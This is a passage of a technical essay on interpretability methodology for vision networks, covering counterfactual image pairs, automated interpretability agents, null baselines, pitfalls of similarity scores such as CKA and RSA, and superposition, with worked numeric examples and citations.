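Suppose a neuron's top-activating images all show birds on water, and its weakest images show empty fields. To find out what the neuron responds to, researchers can collect pictures of all four combinations. The activations here are invented:

| | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| No bird | 3.8 | 0.9 |

Activations differ most, by 3.1, between the picture of a bird on water and the picture of empty land. This suggests a bird detector, but the backgrounds also differ, so the other two pictures are needed to separate the effect of the bird from that of the background.

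Water raises the activation by 3.0 when there is a bird (4.0 − 1.0) and by 2.9 when there is none (3.8 − 0.9), so its average effect is 2.95. A bird raises the activation by 0.2 when the background is water and by 0.1 when it is land, so its average effect is 0.15. The neuron responds to water, or to something that appears with it, and hardly at all to birds.

With *b* for bird, *w* for water, and 1 or 0 for present or absent, the two effects are

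$$E_w=\tfrac12\big[(a_{b1,w1}-a_{b1,w0})+(a_{b0,w1}-a_{b0,w0})\big]$$

$$E_b=\tfrac12\big[(a_{b1,w1}-a_{b0,w1})+(a_{b1,w0}-a_{b0,w0})\big]$$

The two effects always add up to the difference in the extreme pair, here 2.95 + 0.15 = 3.1. A real bird detector, with an effect of 2.95 for the bird and 0.15 for water, would also produce 3.1. Measuring the extreme pair more precisely, or collecting a thousand pairs like it, would not distinguish between the two neurons.

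The averages can also hide a combination. If the activations were 4.0 for the bird on water, 1.0 for the bird on land, and 0.9 for each empty scene, the effects would be 1.5 for water and 1.6 for the bird. This looks like a moderate response to each, but the neuron responds strongly only when both are present. The interaction reveals this. It is the effect of water with a bird minus the effect of water without one:

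$$I=(a_{b1,w1}-a_{b1,w0})-(a_{b0,w1}-a_{b0,w0})$$

It equals 3.0 for this neuron and only 0.1 for the original one.

A real study needs many pictures in each of the four groups, because a single bird may happen to be white or a single lake bright. Each added property doubles the number of groups, so three properties require eight groups and ten require 1,024. Researchers can therefore test only a few suspected properties at once. If they don't think to test reflections, a neuron that responds to reflections will look like one that responds to water.

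### Making counterfactual pairs

Two neighbouring cells of the two-by-two table form a counterfactual pair, in which one chosen property changes and everything else stays as similar as possible. Researchers can make such pairs by drawing them or by mirroring or editing photographs, or they can search for real images that already fit.

Drawing the images gives the most control over how they differ. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that take an image and a text, such as a question, and answer in words. They drew six shapes in six colours and changed only the object, its position or its relation to a second shape. For photographs, they paired pictures of different objects or mirrored a picture to swap left and right.

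Results from Salazar and colleagues show that a finding on drawings may not hold for photographs. They gave a model one image from a pair and replaced the activations for the question's words with those from the other image. When the question asked where an object was, the answer matched the other image for none of the drawings but for 89.9% of the photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that clutter in real scenes is responsible. But the pairs also differed in how much changed between the two images. Mirroring a photograph reverses the whole scene, whereas only one shape had to move in the drawings.

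Mirroring keeps the look of a real photograph, but it can only change properties that involve left and right. It also reverses any writing in the picture, which could affect a neuron that responds to text.

Editing with a generative model can change far more properties. Programs such as InstructPix2Pix edit a picture according to a written instruction, for example to add antelope horns to a horse. The edit may also change the horse's coat or the light, and it may leave faint traces that a network can detect. One check is to make a second edit of similar size that keeps the property in place. If the first edit removes a bird, for example, the second could replace it with a different bird. If the replacement changes the activation as much as the removal does, the activation doesn't indicate whether a bird is present.

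Pairs of real images contain no such traces, but two photographs never differ in only one respect. For object recognition, Salazar and colleagues paired photographs of different objects under the same question. This was enough because they only needed two images with different correct answers, but it would not show which property of an object activates a neuron.

### Pairing real images by optimal assignment

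When researchers have many real images of both kinds, they can use a program to find the best pairs. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) did this to test whether networks represent the step from two to three the same way in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. It tested 46 networks, including ordinary classifiers, with 100 images of each number in each of the four sets.

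A handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in slant and stroke width. To reduce these differences, the researchers paired each 2 with one 3 from the same set so that the total distance between the paired activation vectors was as small as possible:

$$\pi^*=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big\lVert e_k-e'_{\pi(k)}\big\rVert$$

Here *eₖ* is the vector of the *k*-th image of a 2, and π(*k*) is the index of the image of a 3 paired with it. One-to-one assignment of neurons works the same way but maximises a sum of correlations.

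Suppose a network's vectors have only two entries, one for number and one for slant. An upright 2 gives (0, 0), a slanted 2 gives (0, 4), an upright 3 gives (1, 0) and a slanted 3 gives (1, 4). Pairing each 2 with the 3 that has the same slant gives a total distance of 2. Pairing each 2 with the other 3 gives about 8.2, so the program chooses the first pairing, as a person would.

This works because the network in the example represents slant separately. The method assumes that distance between vectors reflects similarity in every property except the chosen one, which Sonthalia and colleagues state openly, and they describe their pairs as approximate. There are at least three ways for the assumption to fail:

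- A network may respond in the same way to slant and to thick strokes. The program could then pair a slanted 2 with a thick, upright 3.
- The distance adds up differences over hundreds of neurons, so a property that affects only one neuron hardly counts. The pairs may be well matched for the layer as a whole but badly matched for that neuron.
- Some properties change along with number. Three dots cover more of the picture than two dots of the same size, and no pairing of such images can remove this difference.

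The pairing also affects the score. Sonthalia and colleagues subtract the vector of each 2 from that of its paired 3, then compute the cosine between this difference and the average difference of the other pairs. In the example, the average difference over all pairs is (1, 0) for either pairing, because every image appears exactly once, but the cosine with this average is 1 for the good pairing and 0.24 for the other. Shorter differences therefore tend to raise the score, whether or not the pairs match in a property a person would recognise.

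The study's null baseline lacks this advantage because it uses random, unmatched pairs drawn from all the image sets for a concept. A fairer baseline would shuffle the labels "2" and "3" within one set and then run the same assignment. Matching seems unlikely to create agreement where there is none, since the average difference does not depend on it, but it could make weak agreement look strong.

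For ten concepts, including number, age and cleanliness, 99.1% of the tests within a single set of images exceeded the baseline, compared with 52.2% of the tests across sets. The tests across sets are more informative because digits and fingers have little in common except number. Within a set, handwritten 2s and 3s have different outlines, so a network could separate them without representing number. For an ordinary vision transformer classifier, 8 of the 12 comparisons across sets were indistinguishable from the baseline, while for a CLIP model all 12 exceeded it.

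The best support for these results comes from an experiment that does not depend on how the images are paired. Sonthalia and colleagues took the average difference from one set and used it to sort images from another set into 2s and 3s. Sorting was more accurate in networks with higher agreement across sets. The average difference is the average 3 minus the average 2, so bad pairs could not have affected the sorting itself.

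### Agents that edit images to test neurons

Making counterfactual pairs by hand would take too long for the thousands of neurons in a network. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) describes MAIA, a system that automates this work by having the vision-language model GPT-4V write and run short programs to test a neuron.

MAIA often starts with the 15 images from ImageNet's validation set that activate a neuron most. It forms a hypothesis, generates or edits images to test it, reads the activations and revises it. In one case, it generated an image of a pet in a bow tie and another of a child in a bow tie, to see whether the neuron responded to the bow tie in both. This is close to a two-by-two design if MAIA also tests the pet and the child without bow ties.

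Rott Shaham and colleagues evaluated MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three networks. GPT-4 used each description of a neuron to write prompts for seven pictures that should activate the neuron and seven neutral ones. MAIA's descriptions predicted activations better than those of MILAN, a program that only describes top-activating images, and often about as well as descriptions by human experts with the same tools.

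The neutral pictures made this an easy test. For the description "intricate masks", they included a red bus and a field of flowers, which look almost nothing like a mask. The description "water birds" would pass for the invented water neuron, because pictures of water birds usually contain water and pictures of a red bus don't. The pictures for all the competing descriptions went into one pool, so the test could reveal a mistake that only one method made, but not one that all the methods made. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test mainly compares the methods with one another.

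They also report that MAIA still needs human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few images. As a partial safeguard, it can ask a new copy of GPT-4V, which has not seen the earlier experiments, to describe the images.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, a successor system with a tool for making controlled counterfactuals by editing images. SAIA can also reuse earlier results in later experiments, which makes it easier to build a full two-by-two design step by step.

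*AnyBottle* (2026) uses the MAIA agent to name a network's learned concepts. Under its instructions, the agent tries one to three prompts or edits at a time and stops when it is confident, with a final answer due after 25 rounds. Small experiments take little compute, but this stopping rule could worsen the problem of small samples, because the agent may stop after two edited pictures happen to support its hypothesis, before it finds one that contradicts it.

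### The contrast image sets the result

Measuring how much a neuron responds to an image requires a second image for comparison, and the result can depend as much on the second image as on the first. In the two-by-two table, the neuron's activation for the bird on water is 3.1 higher than for empty land and 3.0 higher than for a bird on land, but only 0.2 higher than for water alone.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, measured this effect in PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model. They studied learned directions instead of single neurons, in groups related to reading text, spatial relations and unsafe content. They kept the text input fixed and replaced the correct image with another image from the same evaluation set, a plain grey image or random noise. Over 300 samples for each learned direction, the average activation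 fell by these amounts:

| Learned directions for | Another image | Grey image | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 16.6% | 36.8% | 28.7% |
| Spatial relations | 7.2% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| Unsafe content | 4.2% | 21.8% | 8.6% |

The loss for reading text is more than twice as large when the replacement is a grey image as when it is another image from the set. Batra and colleagues explain that a replacement from the same set still contains some of the property that the learned direction tracks. For example, if the replacement also contains writing, the model still has text to read.

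The contrast image even changes which group seems to depend more on the image. With a grey image, the group for unsafe content loses far more activation than the group for spatial relations. With another image or with noise, it loses less. (Batra and colleagues write that the grey image is the most disruptive replacement throughout, but their own figures show a larger loss with noise for spatial relations.)

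The best of the three replacements depends on what is being tested. Replacing the picture with a grey image tests whether its content affects the activation at all, while using another image from the set tests whether the picture has an effect beyond what the set has in common. Only a counterfactual image isolates a single property. Grey images and noise are unlike ordinary photographs, so an activation may change because the input is unusual rather than because something is missing from it. A reported 30% fall in activation is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the replacement.

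### A procedure for choosing pairs

The following procedure uses the bird and water example, but it works for any property that researchers can change or label.

1. **Write down the question and the criterion before looking at activations.** For instance, the question might be whether water raises the neuron's activation more than a bird does. People who have not seen the activations should decide which pictures contain water.
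2. **Divide the photographs into two halves, one for exploring and one for confirming.** Divide the original photographs, not the pairs. Edited copies of one photograph have to stay in the same half, and so do any pairs that share a photograph. A large number of pairs can otherwise give false confidence, since many of them may reuse the same few photographs, as in SPair-71k.
3. **Explore freely in the first half.** Top-activating images, distances in the network under study and agents such as MAIA are all acceptable here, because the result is only a hypothesis.
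4. **Vary one property at a time and match the rest.** Make all four combinations of bird and water for each scene. Ask people whether anything else changed, and compare simple measurements such as brightness. If the pictures are edited, include edits that leave both the bird and the water in place.
5. **Name the contrast image and decide what result would count against the hypothesis.** A reasonable rule would be to give up the water hypothesis if the average effect of water is no larger than that of the bird.
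6. **Run the test once on the second half and report every pair.** If the effect of water was 2.95 in the first half and is 1.2 in the second, 1.2 is the better estimate, because the researchers did not use those photographs to form the hypothesis.

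## Which shared patterns arise from chance or from the images themselves?

Even carefully chosen image pairs can produce matching activations for reasons unrelated to what a network has learned. Two unrelated images will activate a few of the same neurons by chance, and two images with similar pixels produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network. To interpret a score, researchers need a null baseline, the score that the same procedure gives when there is no real shared pattern.

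### How many active neurons do unrelated images share?

Suppose a layer has 2,048 neurons, and each is active for 10% of images, independently of the others. An image then activates about 205 neurons. Each neuron has a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of being active for both of two unrelated images, so the images share about 20 active neurons on average. The standard deviation is about 4.5, so a pair that shares 28 is unremarkable.

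The number is much higher for a pair chosen because it has the most overlap. Among all pairs of a thousand images, that pair would probably share more than 40 active neurons. A researcher who looked only at that pair could easily start explaining what the two images have in common.

In real networks, some neurons are active more often than others, which raises the overlap. If neuron *k* is active for a share *pₖ* of images, the expected number of shared neurons is the sum of *pₖ*² over the layer. If half of the neurons are active for 18% of images and half for 2%, the average is still 10%, but two unrelated images now share about 34 neurons on average. When neurons tend to fire together, such as several that respond to fur, the expected number stays the same but the actual number varies more between pairs. Measuring the overlap of many random pairs from the same image set accounts for both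 effects without a formula.

### The best of 2,048 correlations

Matching neurons between networks involves a similar search. Suppose a neuron in one network has no counterpart among the 2,048 neurons of a layer in another. Over 20 images, its correlation with any one of them usually lies between −0.44 and 0.44, but the highest of the 2,048 correlations will be about 0.7 by chance.

This calculation assumes that the activations are independent and roughly normally distributed. The square of a single correlation over *n* images then follows a known distribution, which *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives as

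$$r^2\sim\mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\tfrac12,\;\tfrac{n-2}{2}\right)$$

The typical best correlation among *m* candidates is the value that each candidate has about a 0.7/*m* chance of exceeding, which gives an even chance that at least one does. The last column below applies this to the best match anywhere between two layers of 2,048 neurons each, a search over 4.2 million pairs.

| Images | Best match for one neuron | Best match between the two layers |
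|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

A correlation of 0.5 is therefore strong evidence of a match over 5,000 images and no evidence over 20.

Predicting one neuron from several others raises the chance level further, because there are many more combinations to choose from. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive the distribution of the highest correlation that such combinations would reach by chance. In one of their examples, a model used 25 out of 47,292 genetic measurements to predict another measurement in 90 people, and its predictions correlated at 0.92 with the true values. They argue that we should compare this correlation with the best fit that 25 unrelated measurements could give.

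Layers with a rectifier can produce much higher chance correlations than the table suggests. A neuron that is active for only one of the 20 images has a correlation of exactly 1 with every other neuron that is active for that image alone. If each neuron is active for 10% of images, about 28 of the 2,048 candidates would match such a neuron perfectly by chance.

Counting every position in an activation map as a separate observation does not solve this, because neighbouring positions often show the same object. Twenty images with maps of 13 by 13 give 3,380 numbers per neuron, but far fewer independent observations.

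### Choosing and testing on the same images

Circular analysis, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* also calls "double dipping", means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Suppose researchers run ten pictures of birds and ten of empty fields through a network, then report the neuron whose activation differs most between the two groups. Even if none of the 2,048 neurons distinguishes birds from fields, an ordinary significance test on that neuron will probably give a p-value below 0.001. The neuron's expected difference on 20 new pictures is zero.

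Circularity can also create a false trend. In an example from *Ten common statistical mistakes*, researchers find no overall change in how strongly a population of neurons fires, so they divide the neurons by their initial activity. The quiet ones then seem to have become more active. But some of them were quiet only by chance during the first measurement and would have returned towards their usual level anyway.

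*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) disputes a finding about classifiers on similar grounds. Nasr and colleagues had reported that a network trained only to recognise objects contained neurons that respond to the number of objects in a picture. They used 336 pictures, seven for each combination of 16 numbers and three styles of drawing. They counted a neuron as number-selective if its activation depended significantly on number (*p* < 0.01), but not on style or on the combination of the two. This was true of 9.6% of the 37,632 neurons in the last convolutional layer.

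When Zhang and Wu repeated the test with more pictures, about 2% of neurons passed with 20 pictures per combination, and none passed with 80. In an untrained network, 12.8% of neurons passed with the original seven pictures per combination.

Zhang and Wu concluded that the original sample was too small, but chance alone can't explain why 9.6% of neurons passed, because only about 1% of neurons with no response to number should reach *p* < 0.01. More pictures also make it easier to detect a slight effect of style, and any such effect disqualifies a neuron. The decline to zero is therefore consistent with neurons that respond to number and weakly to style. I think the untrained network is stronger evidence, because it suggests that whatever the test detected with 336 pictures did not come from learning to recognise objects. Neurons can also pass the test with many pictures, as about 60% did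 with 100 per combination in a network that Zhang and Wu trained to count.

Nasr and colleagues had also grouped the neurons by the number that activated them most and averaged each group's responses. The curves resembled those of neurons in monkeys. But if the same pictures determine both a neuron's preferred number and its curve, the curve has to peak at that number. This doesn't guarantee the gradual decline on either side, but Zhang and Wu found similar curves in untrained networks.

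Testing a claim that a neuron responds to only one thing also requires new images. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) cites an estimate that 50 to 150 untested images would also have activated the Jennifer Aniston cell. The paper avoids this problem by using a task small enough to test every possible input, which is impossible with photographs.

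### Similarity matrices and the scores built on them

Many comparisons of whole layers start from a similarity matrix, a table showing how similar a layer's activation vectors are for each pair of images in a set. For 20 images, the table has 20 rows and 20 columns and covers 190 pairs of different images.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works like Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of colour-sorting networks. It correlates the entries above the diagonals of the two matrices. These entries are often distances instead of similarities, and some researchers correlate their ranks instead of their values.

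Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its simplest form, fills each matrix with dot products. It first subtracts each neuron's average over the images, then computes the cosine between the two matrices as if each were one long list:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}L_{ab}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}K_{ab}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{a,b}L_{ab}^2}}$$

Here *K* and *L* are the centred matrices of the two layers, and *a* and *b* are images. The score runs from 0 to 1.

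Reordering a layer's neurons doesn't change CKA or RSA. Neither does rotating all of its activation vectors together, because, as Klabunde and colleagues explain, rotations preserve the angles and distances between the vectors.

### Similar pixels produce similar activations

Two photographs of a bright sky have similar pixels, so even random filters will respond to them similarly. If two networks both preserve such similarities, their matrices will be similar, regardless of what either network has learned.

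Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, using 20 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They made two random networks by adding a large amount of noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. In the first layer, the CKA between the random networks was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between the trained network and a version trained further on CIFAR-10, although these two should have had far more in common.

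Their correction estimates how much of each similarity matrix the pixels can explain, then subtracts it. If *K*⁰ is the similarity matrix of the images' pixels and *K* is that of a layer, the corrected matrix is

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{a,b}K^0_{ab}K_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b}(K^0_{ab})^2}$$

This is a linear regression of the layer's similarities on the pixels' similarities, and *K′* contains what is left over. CKA or RSA then compares the corrected matrices. (For CKA, an extra step removes negative eigenvalues, which a matrix of dot products cannot have.)

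Suppose three image pairs have pixel similarities of 1, 2 and 2. One network gives them similarities of 4, 3 and 4, and another gives 0, 5 and 4. The cosine between the two networks' lists is 0.76. For both networks, α̂ is 2, so the correction subtracts twice the pixel similarities, or 2, 4 and 4. This leaves 2, −1 and 0 for the first network and −2, 1 and 0 for the second. The cosine between these is −1, so all of the apparent agreement came from the pixels.

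In the demonstration with 20 photographs, the correction lowered the random networks' score from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained networks' score from 0.95 to 0.72. The trained networks then scored higher than the random ones, as expected.

Cui and colleagues ran a larger test of how often the scores could tell trained networks from random ones. They compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 50 others trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of these 50 pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by adding noise to the trained weights or by shuffling those weights within each layer.

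| Block of layers | CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction helps a lot in blocks 3 and 4, but from block 5 onwards it almost never separates the trained pairs from the random ones. For RSA, it works only in the first two blocks.

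Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers of the trained networks may really differ, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have different categories. They also acknowledge that the influence of the pixels may not be simply additive in deep layers. Subtracting the similarities of the previous layer instead of those of the pixels improved detection in deep layers, but it also removes whatever the two networks had in common up to that previous layer.

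The correction accounts only for similarity in raw pixel values. Two pictures of different patches of grass can have quite dissimilar pixels but the same texture, and a random network may also respond to that texture.

### Networks with the same function but different matrices

A low score can also be misleading. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that two networks can encode the same information equally well and still have different similarity matrices. This can happen when the image set has a symmetry, for example when it contains every object at every angle.

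The simplest example has four neurons that encode a direction, such as that of an arrow. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the arrow and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

Suppose the preferred directions in one network are right, up, left and down. An arrow in any of these directions gives one neuron an activation of 1 and the others 0, so the dot product of any two of the four activation vectors is 0. In a second network, the preferred directions differ from these by 45 degrees. Each arrow now activates two neurons at about 0.71, and arrows at right angles share one of them, so the dot product of their activation vectors is 0.5. For these four arrows, the CKA between the networks is 0.82 instead of 1.

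Both networks represent the arrow's direction perfectly. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the two networks can do equally well on any task that treats all directions alike, as long as the next layer's weights rotate with the preferred directions. The equivalence doesn't hold if, for example, telling up from down matters more than telling other directions apart.

Subtracting the similarity of the inputs does not help in this example. Arrows at right angles have an input similarity of 0, so the correction leaves their entries unchanged, and the difference between 0 and 0.5 remains. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that Cui and colleagues' method cannot remove such differences in general.

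The effect shrinks as more neurons cover the same range. If each neuron responds to half of all directions, the similarity of two arrows can vary by up to 0.5 with four neurons but only by about 0.025 with 16. A layer with many neurons can still behave like a small one if many of them respond to the same directions. In one experiment, training made 15 neurons line up along only four directions.

The researchers also trained 1,000 small autoencoders on rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. How well a network reproduced the images was unrelated to where its neurons' preferred angles fell (correlation 0.03). But the further apart two networks' preferred angles were, the lower their CKA (correlation −0.91).

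The evidence for image classifiers is much weaker. The similarity matrices of a pretrained ResNet-18 and a ConvNeXt changed when a series of rotated images started at a different angle. Classifiers usually do not treat all orientations alike, so these differences may matter to the network's function. The researchers present them only as proof that the matrices can change. Matrices could also differ between networks that work equally well. For example, a second network with ten curve detectors at orientations halfway between those of InceptionV1's detectors could represent curves just as well, but neither its similarity matrix nor its individual neurons would match InceptionV1's.

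### Easily learned features dominate the scores

Similarity scores depend more on features that cause large differences in activation, whether or not those features matter more to the output. Suppose one feature changes a neuron's activation from −3 to 3, and another changes a different neuron's activation from −1 to 1. The squared distance between two images is 36 if they differ only in the first feature and 4 if they differ only in the second. A network can still use both features equally well, because the next layer can give the second neuron a larger weight.

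*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports such imbalances in trained networks. In the simplest experiment, a network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had two tasks. The easy task was to report one of the inputs, and the hard task was to report whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in its last hidden layer. Training on the hard task first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

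This imbalance distorted RSA. Two networks that had both learned hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. The effect appeared with cosine distances as well as ordinary ones.

It is hard to predict which feature will dominate for images. Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour was the easiest to learn and dominated the last convolutional features of plain networks, but shape dominated in ResNets. When each image had three objects and the labels had only two values, both types of network favoured colour and texture over shape.

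Two classifiers could score high because they share one strong feature, such as colour, or score low even though both rely on a weaker feature. Researchers can test for this by recomputing the score on images that do not vary in the suspected feature, for example by converting them all to greyscale. Greyscale images are unusual inputs for most classifiers, so photographs with similar colours would be better if enough are available.

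### Calibrating scores with shuffled images

A score can also be high because the networks are large. If a layer has far more neurons than there are images, and the neurons respond independently, any two images will have nearly unrelated activation vectors. The similarity matrix then has large values on its diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so the matrices of two such layers will look alike even if the layers have nothing in common.

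If two unrelated layers each have *d* independent neurons with normally distributed activations, their CKA over *n* images is about *d*/(*d* + *n*). For 2,048 neurons, this is 0.67 with 1,024 images and 0.99 with 20. Real neurons are correlated, so chance usually raises CKA by less than this, but it may have contributed to the score of 0.99 in the demonstration with 20 photographs. The pixel correction would also remove some of this chance similarity, because the pixel matrix has a large diagonal too.

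Klabunde and colleagues describe even more vulnerable measures, whose values stay the same under every invertible linear transformation of a layer. When there are more neurons than images, these measures can rate almost any two layers as identical.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the score *s* for the two layers on the same images.
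2. Shuffle the order of the images for one layer, so that the activations for a bird in one layer line up with those for, say, a truck in the other. Compute the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. Gröger and colleagues use 200 shuffles in their synthetic tests.
4. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed, counting the original score among them.
5. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and the highest possible score, *s*ₘₐₓ, becomes 1:

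$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\;0\right)$$

For example, a CKA of 0.75 with a threshold of 0.70 becomes (0.75 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or about 0.17. The shuffles also give a *p*-value of (*b* + 1)/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of shuffles and *b* is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the original.

Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 48 layers have 2,304, so a high score is more likely to arise by chance in deeper networks. Calibrating each pair separately does not fix this. Gröger and colleagues instead apply each shuffle to all layers at once and record the highest score over all pairs. They set the threshold from these recorded scores, so it accounts for the number of pairs searched.

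The same method works for matched neurons. Researchers can shuffle the images for one network, repeat the entire matching procedure and record the highest correlation. If only 5% of shuffles produce a correlation above 0.72, any match above 0.72 in the unshuffled data is unlikely to be due to chance. This takes a few hundred shuffles, whereas testing 2,048 matches one by one, with the usual correction for multiple tests, would take about 41,000.

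### What survives the calibration?

Gröger and colleagues used their method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks' representations of the world converge as the networks become more capable. They compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures and their captions, in 204 combinations. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. After calibration, the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with size.

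Calibration affected a measure based on nearest neighbours much less. Its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. For each picture, the measure takes the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model, and counts how many items appear in both lists. About 1% would by chance. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

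*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it links all the items into a single network with the shortest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, then counts the links two models share. After the same calibration, this overlap also generally rose with capability. When the lengths of the shared links had to agree as well, the scores fell and the trend flattened.

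The new measure overlaps with the local one, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, so some of the "global" agreement could be the same local agreement. Both papers report that distances match poorly. This suggests that two networks may rank the same images as most alike even when their similarity scores for those images differ. The evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models, so it may not apply to two image classifiers.

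### What each baseline rules out

Shuffling the images does not control for the effect of similar pixels. It breaks the link between the two networks' responses to the same picture, which also removes the influence of that picture's pixels from the baseline. Two random networks could therefore score far above their shuffled baseline. The other common baselines fail to rule out different explanations.

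| Baseline | What it rules out | What could still explain a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled images | Chance agreement, including the effects of wide layers and of searching for the best match | Similar pixels, or anything else in the images that both networks respond to |
| Untrained networks | Agreement that the images and the network's design produce without training | A learned response to something unintended, such as the background |
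| Held-out images | Luck in choosing the neurons, pairs or hypothesis | A confound that is present in both halves of the images |

If the data contains groups of related images, researchers should shuffle whole groups. For example, if a set contains ten edited copies of each of 100 photographs, shuffling all 1,000 images individually separates the copies, which can make the threshold too low. Researchers can also test a narrower claim by shuffling images only within each category. The baseline then includes any agreement that comes from the category itself, so a score above it requires the networks to agree on differences between images in the same category, such as two photographs of tench.

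The conclusion can depend on how the untrained networks were made random. In the third block of Cui and colleagues' networks, the uncorrected CKA separated all trained pairs from networks with shuffled weights but none from networks with added noise. Shuffling keeps the original spread of the weights, while the noise greatly increases it. A study should therefore report how it made its untrained networks and, ideally, try more than one method. The study of how matches grow with network size compared Rosetta neurons with both an untrained and a shuffled baseline.

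Held-out images are less informative the more they resemble the first set. Zhang and Wu's counting network was 95.6% accurate on new pictures made in the same way as its training pictures, but its accuracy fell to 64.2% when they increased the variation in object size by 50%. The first test did not reveal that the network's counting depended on object size, because the held-out pictures had the same range of sizes as the training pictures.

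## Can two images share activations without sharing content?

A match between two images' activations can exceed every baseline even when the images don't share content. For example, if a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a car may both activate it.

### A cat, or a car and a boat?

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron A responds to cats and cars, and neuron B responds to cats and boats. Each object adds 1 to the activation of every neuron that responds to it.

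| Picture | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 |
| Car and boat | 1 | 1 |

The cat and the car both activate neuron A, although the pictures have nothing in common. Comparing the whole layer helps, because only the cat activates neuron B, and the cosine similarity is 0.71 instead of 1. But a picture of a car next to a boat gives (1, 1), the same vector as the cat, so no score computed from this layer can distinguish that picture from the cat.

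The next layer can't distinguish the two images either. It might detect cats by adding the two activations, subtracting 1 and applying a rectifier. The result is 1 for a cat and 0 for a car or a boat alone, but it is also 1 for a car with a boat. This cat detector still works well if cars and boats rarely appear together, so a network can overlap features this way with little loss of accuracy.

Both neurons are polysemantic, but the two pictures have the same vector because of superposition, since the layer represents three features with two neurons. Adding a neuron C that responds to cars and boats would make the vectors different. A cat would then give (1, 1, 0), and a car with a boat would give (1, 1, 2). All three neurons would be polysemantic, but the amount of "cat" in a picture would always be (A + B − C)/2. A layer can therefore consist entirely of polysemantic neurons and still have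 a different vector for every combination of objects.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, looked for superposition in ResNet-50 and VGG-16. They used dictionary learning to find learned directions, then measured how closely each direction resembles a single neuron. For a direction *d* in a layer of *p* neurons, the score is

$$H(d)=\frac{\sqrt{p}-\lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p}-1}$$

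where ‖*d*‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries, which are never negative here, and ‖*d*‖₂ is its length. The score is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for a direction spread evenly over the layer. The directions in ResNet-50 were less aligned with single neurons than those in VGG-16, and Colin and colleagues concluded that ResNet-50 has more superposition.

This evidence is indirect. In the two-neuron example, the directions for cat, car and boat score 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67. In the three-neuron version, which has no superposition, each direction scores only 0.43. A low score shows that features are spread over several neurons, which makes comparing single neurons unreliable, but it doesn't show that there are more features than neurons.

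### Copying another image's activations

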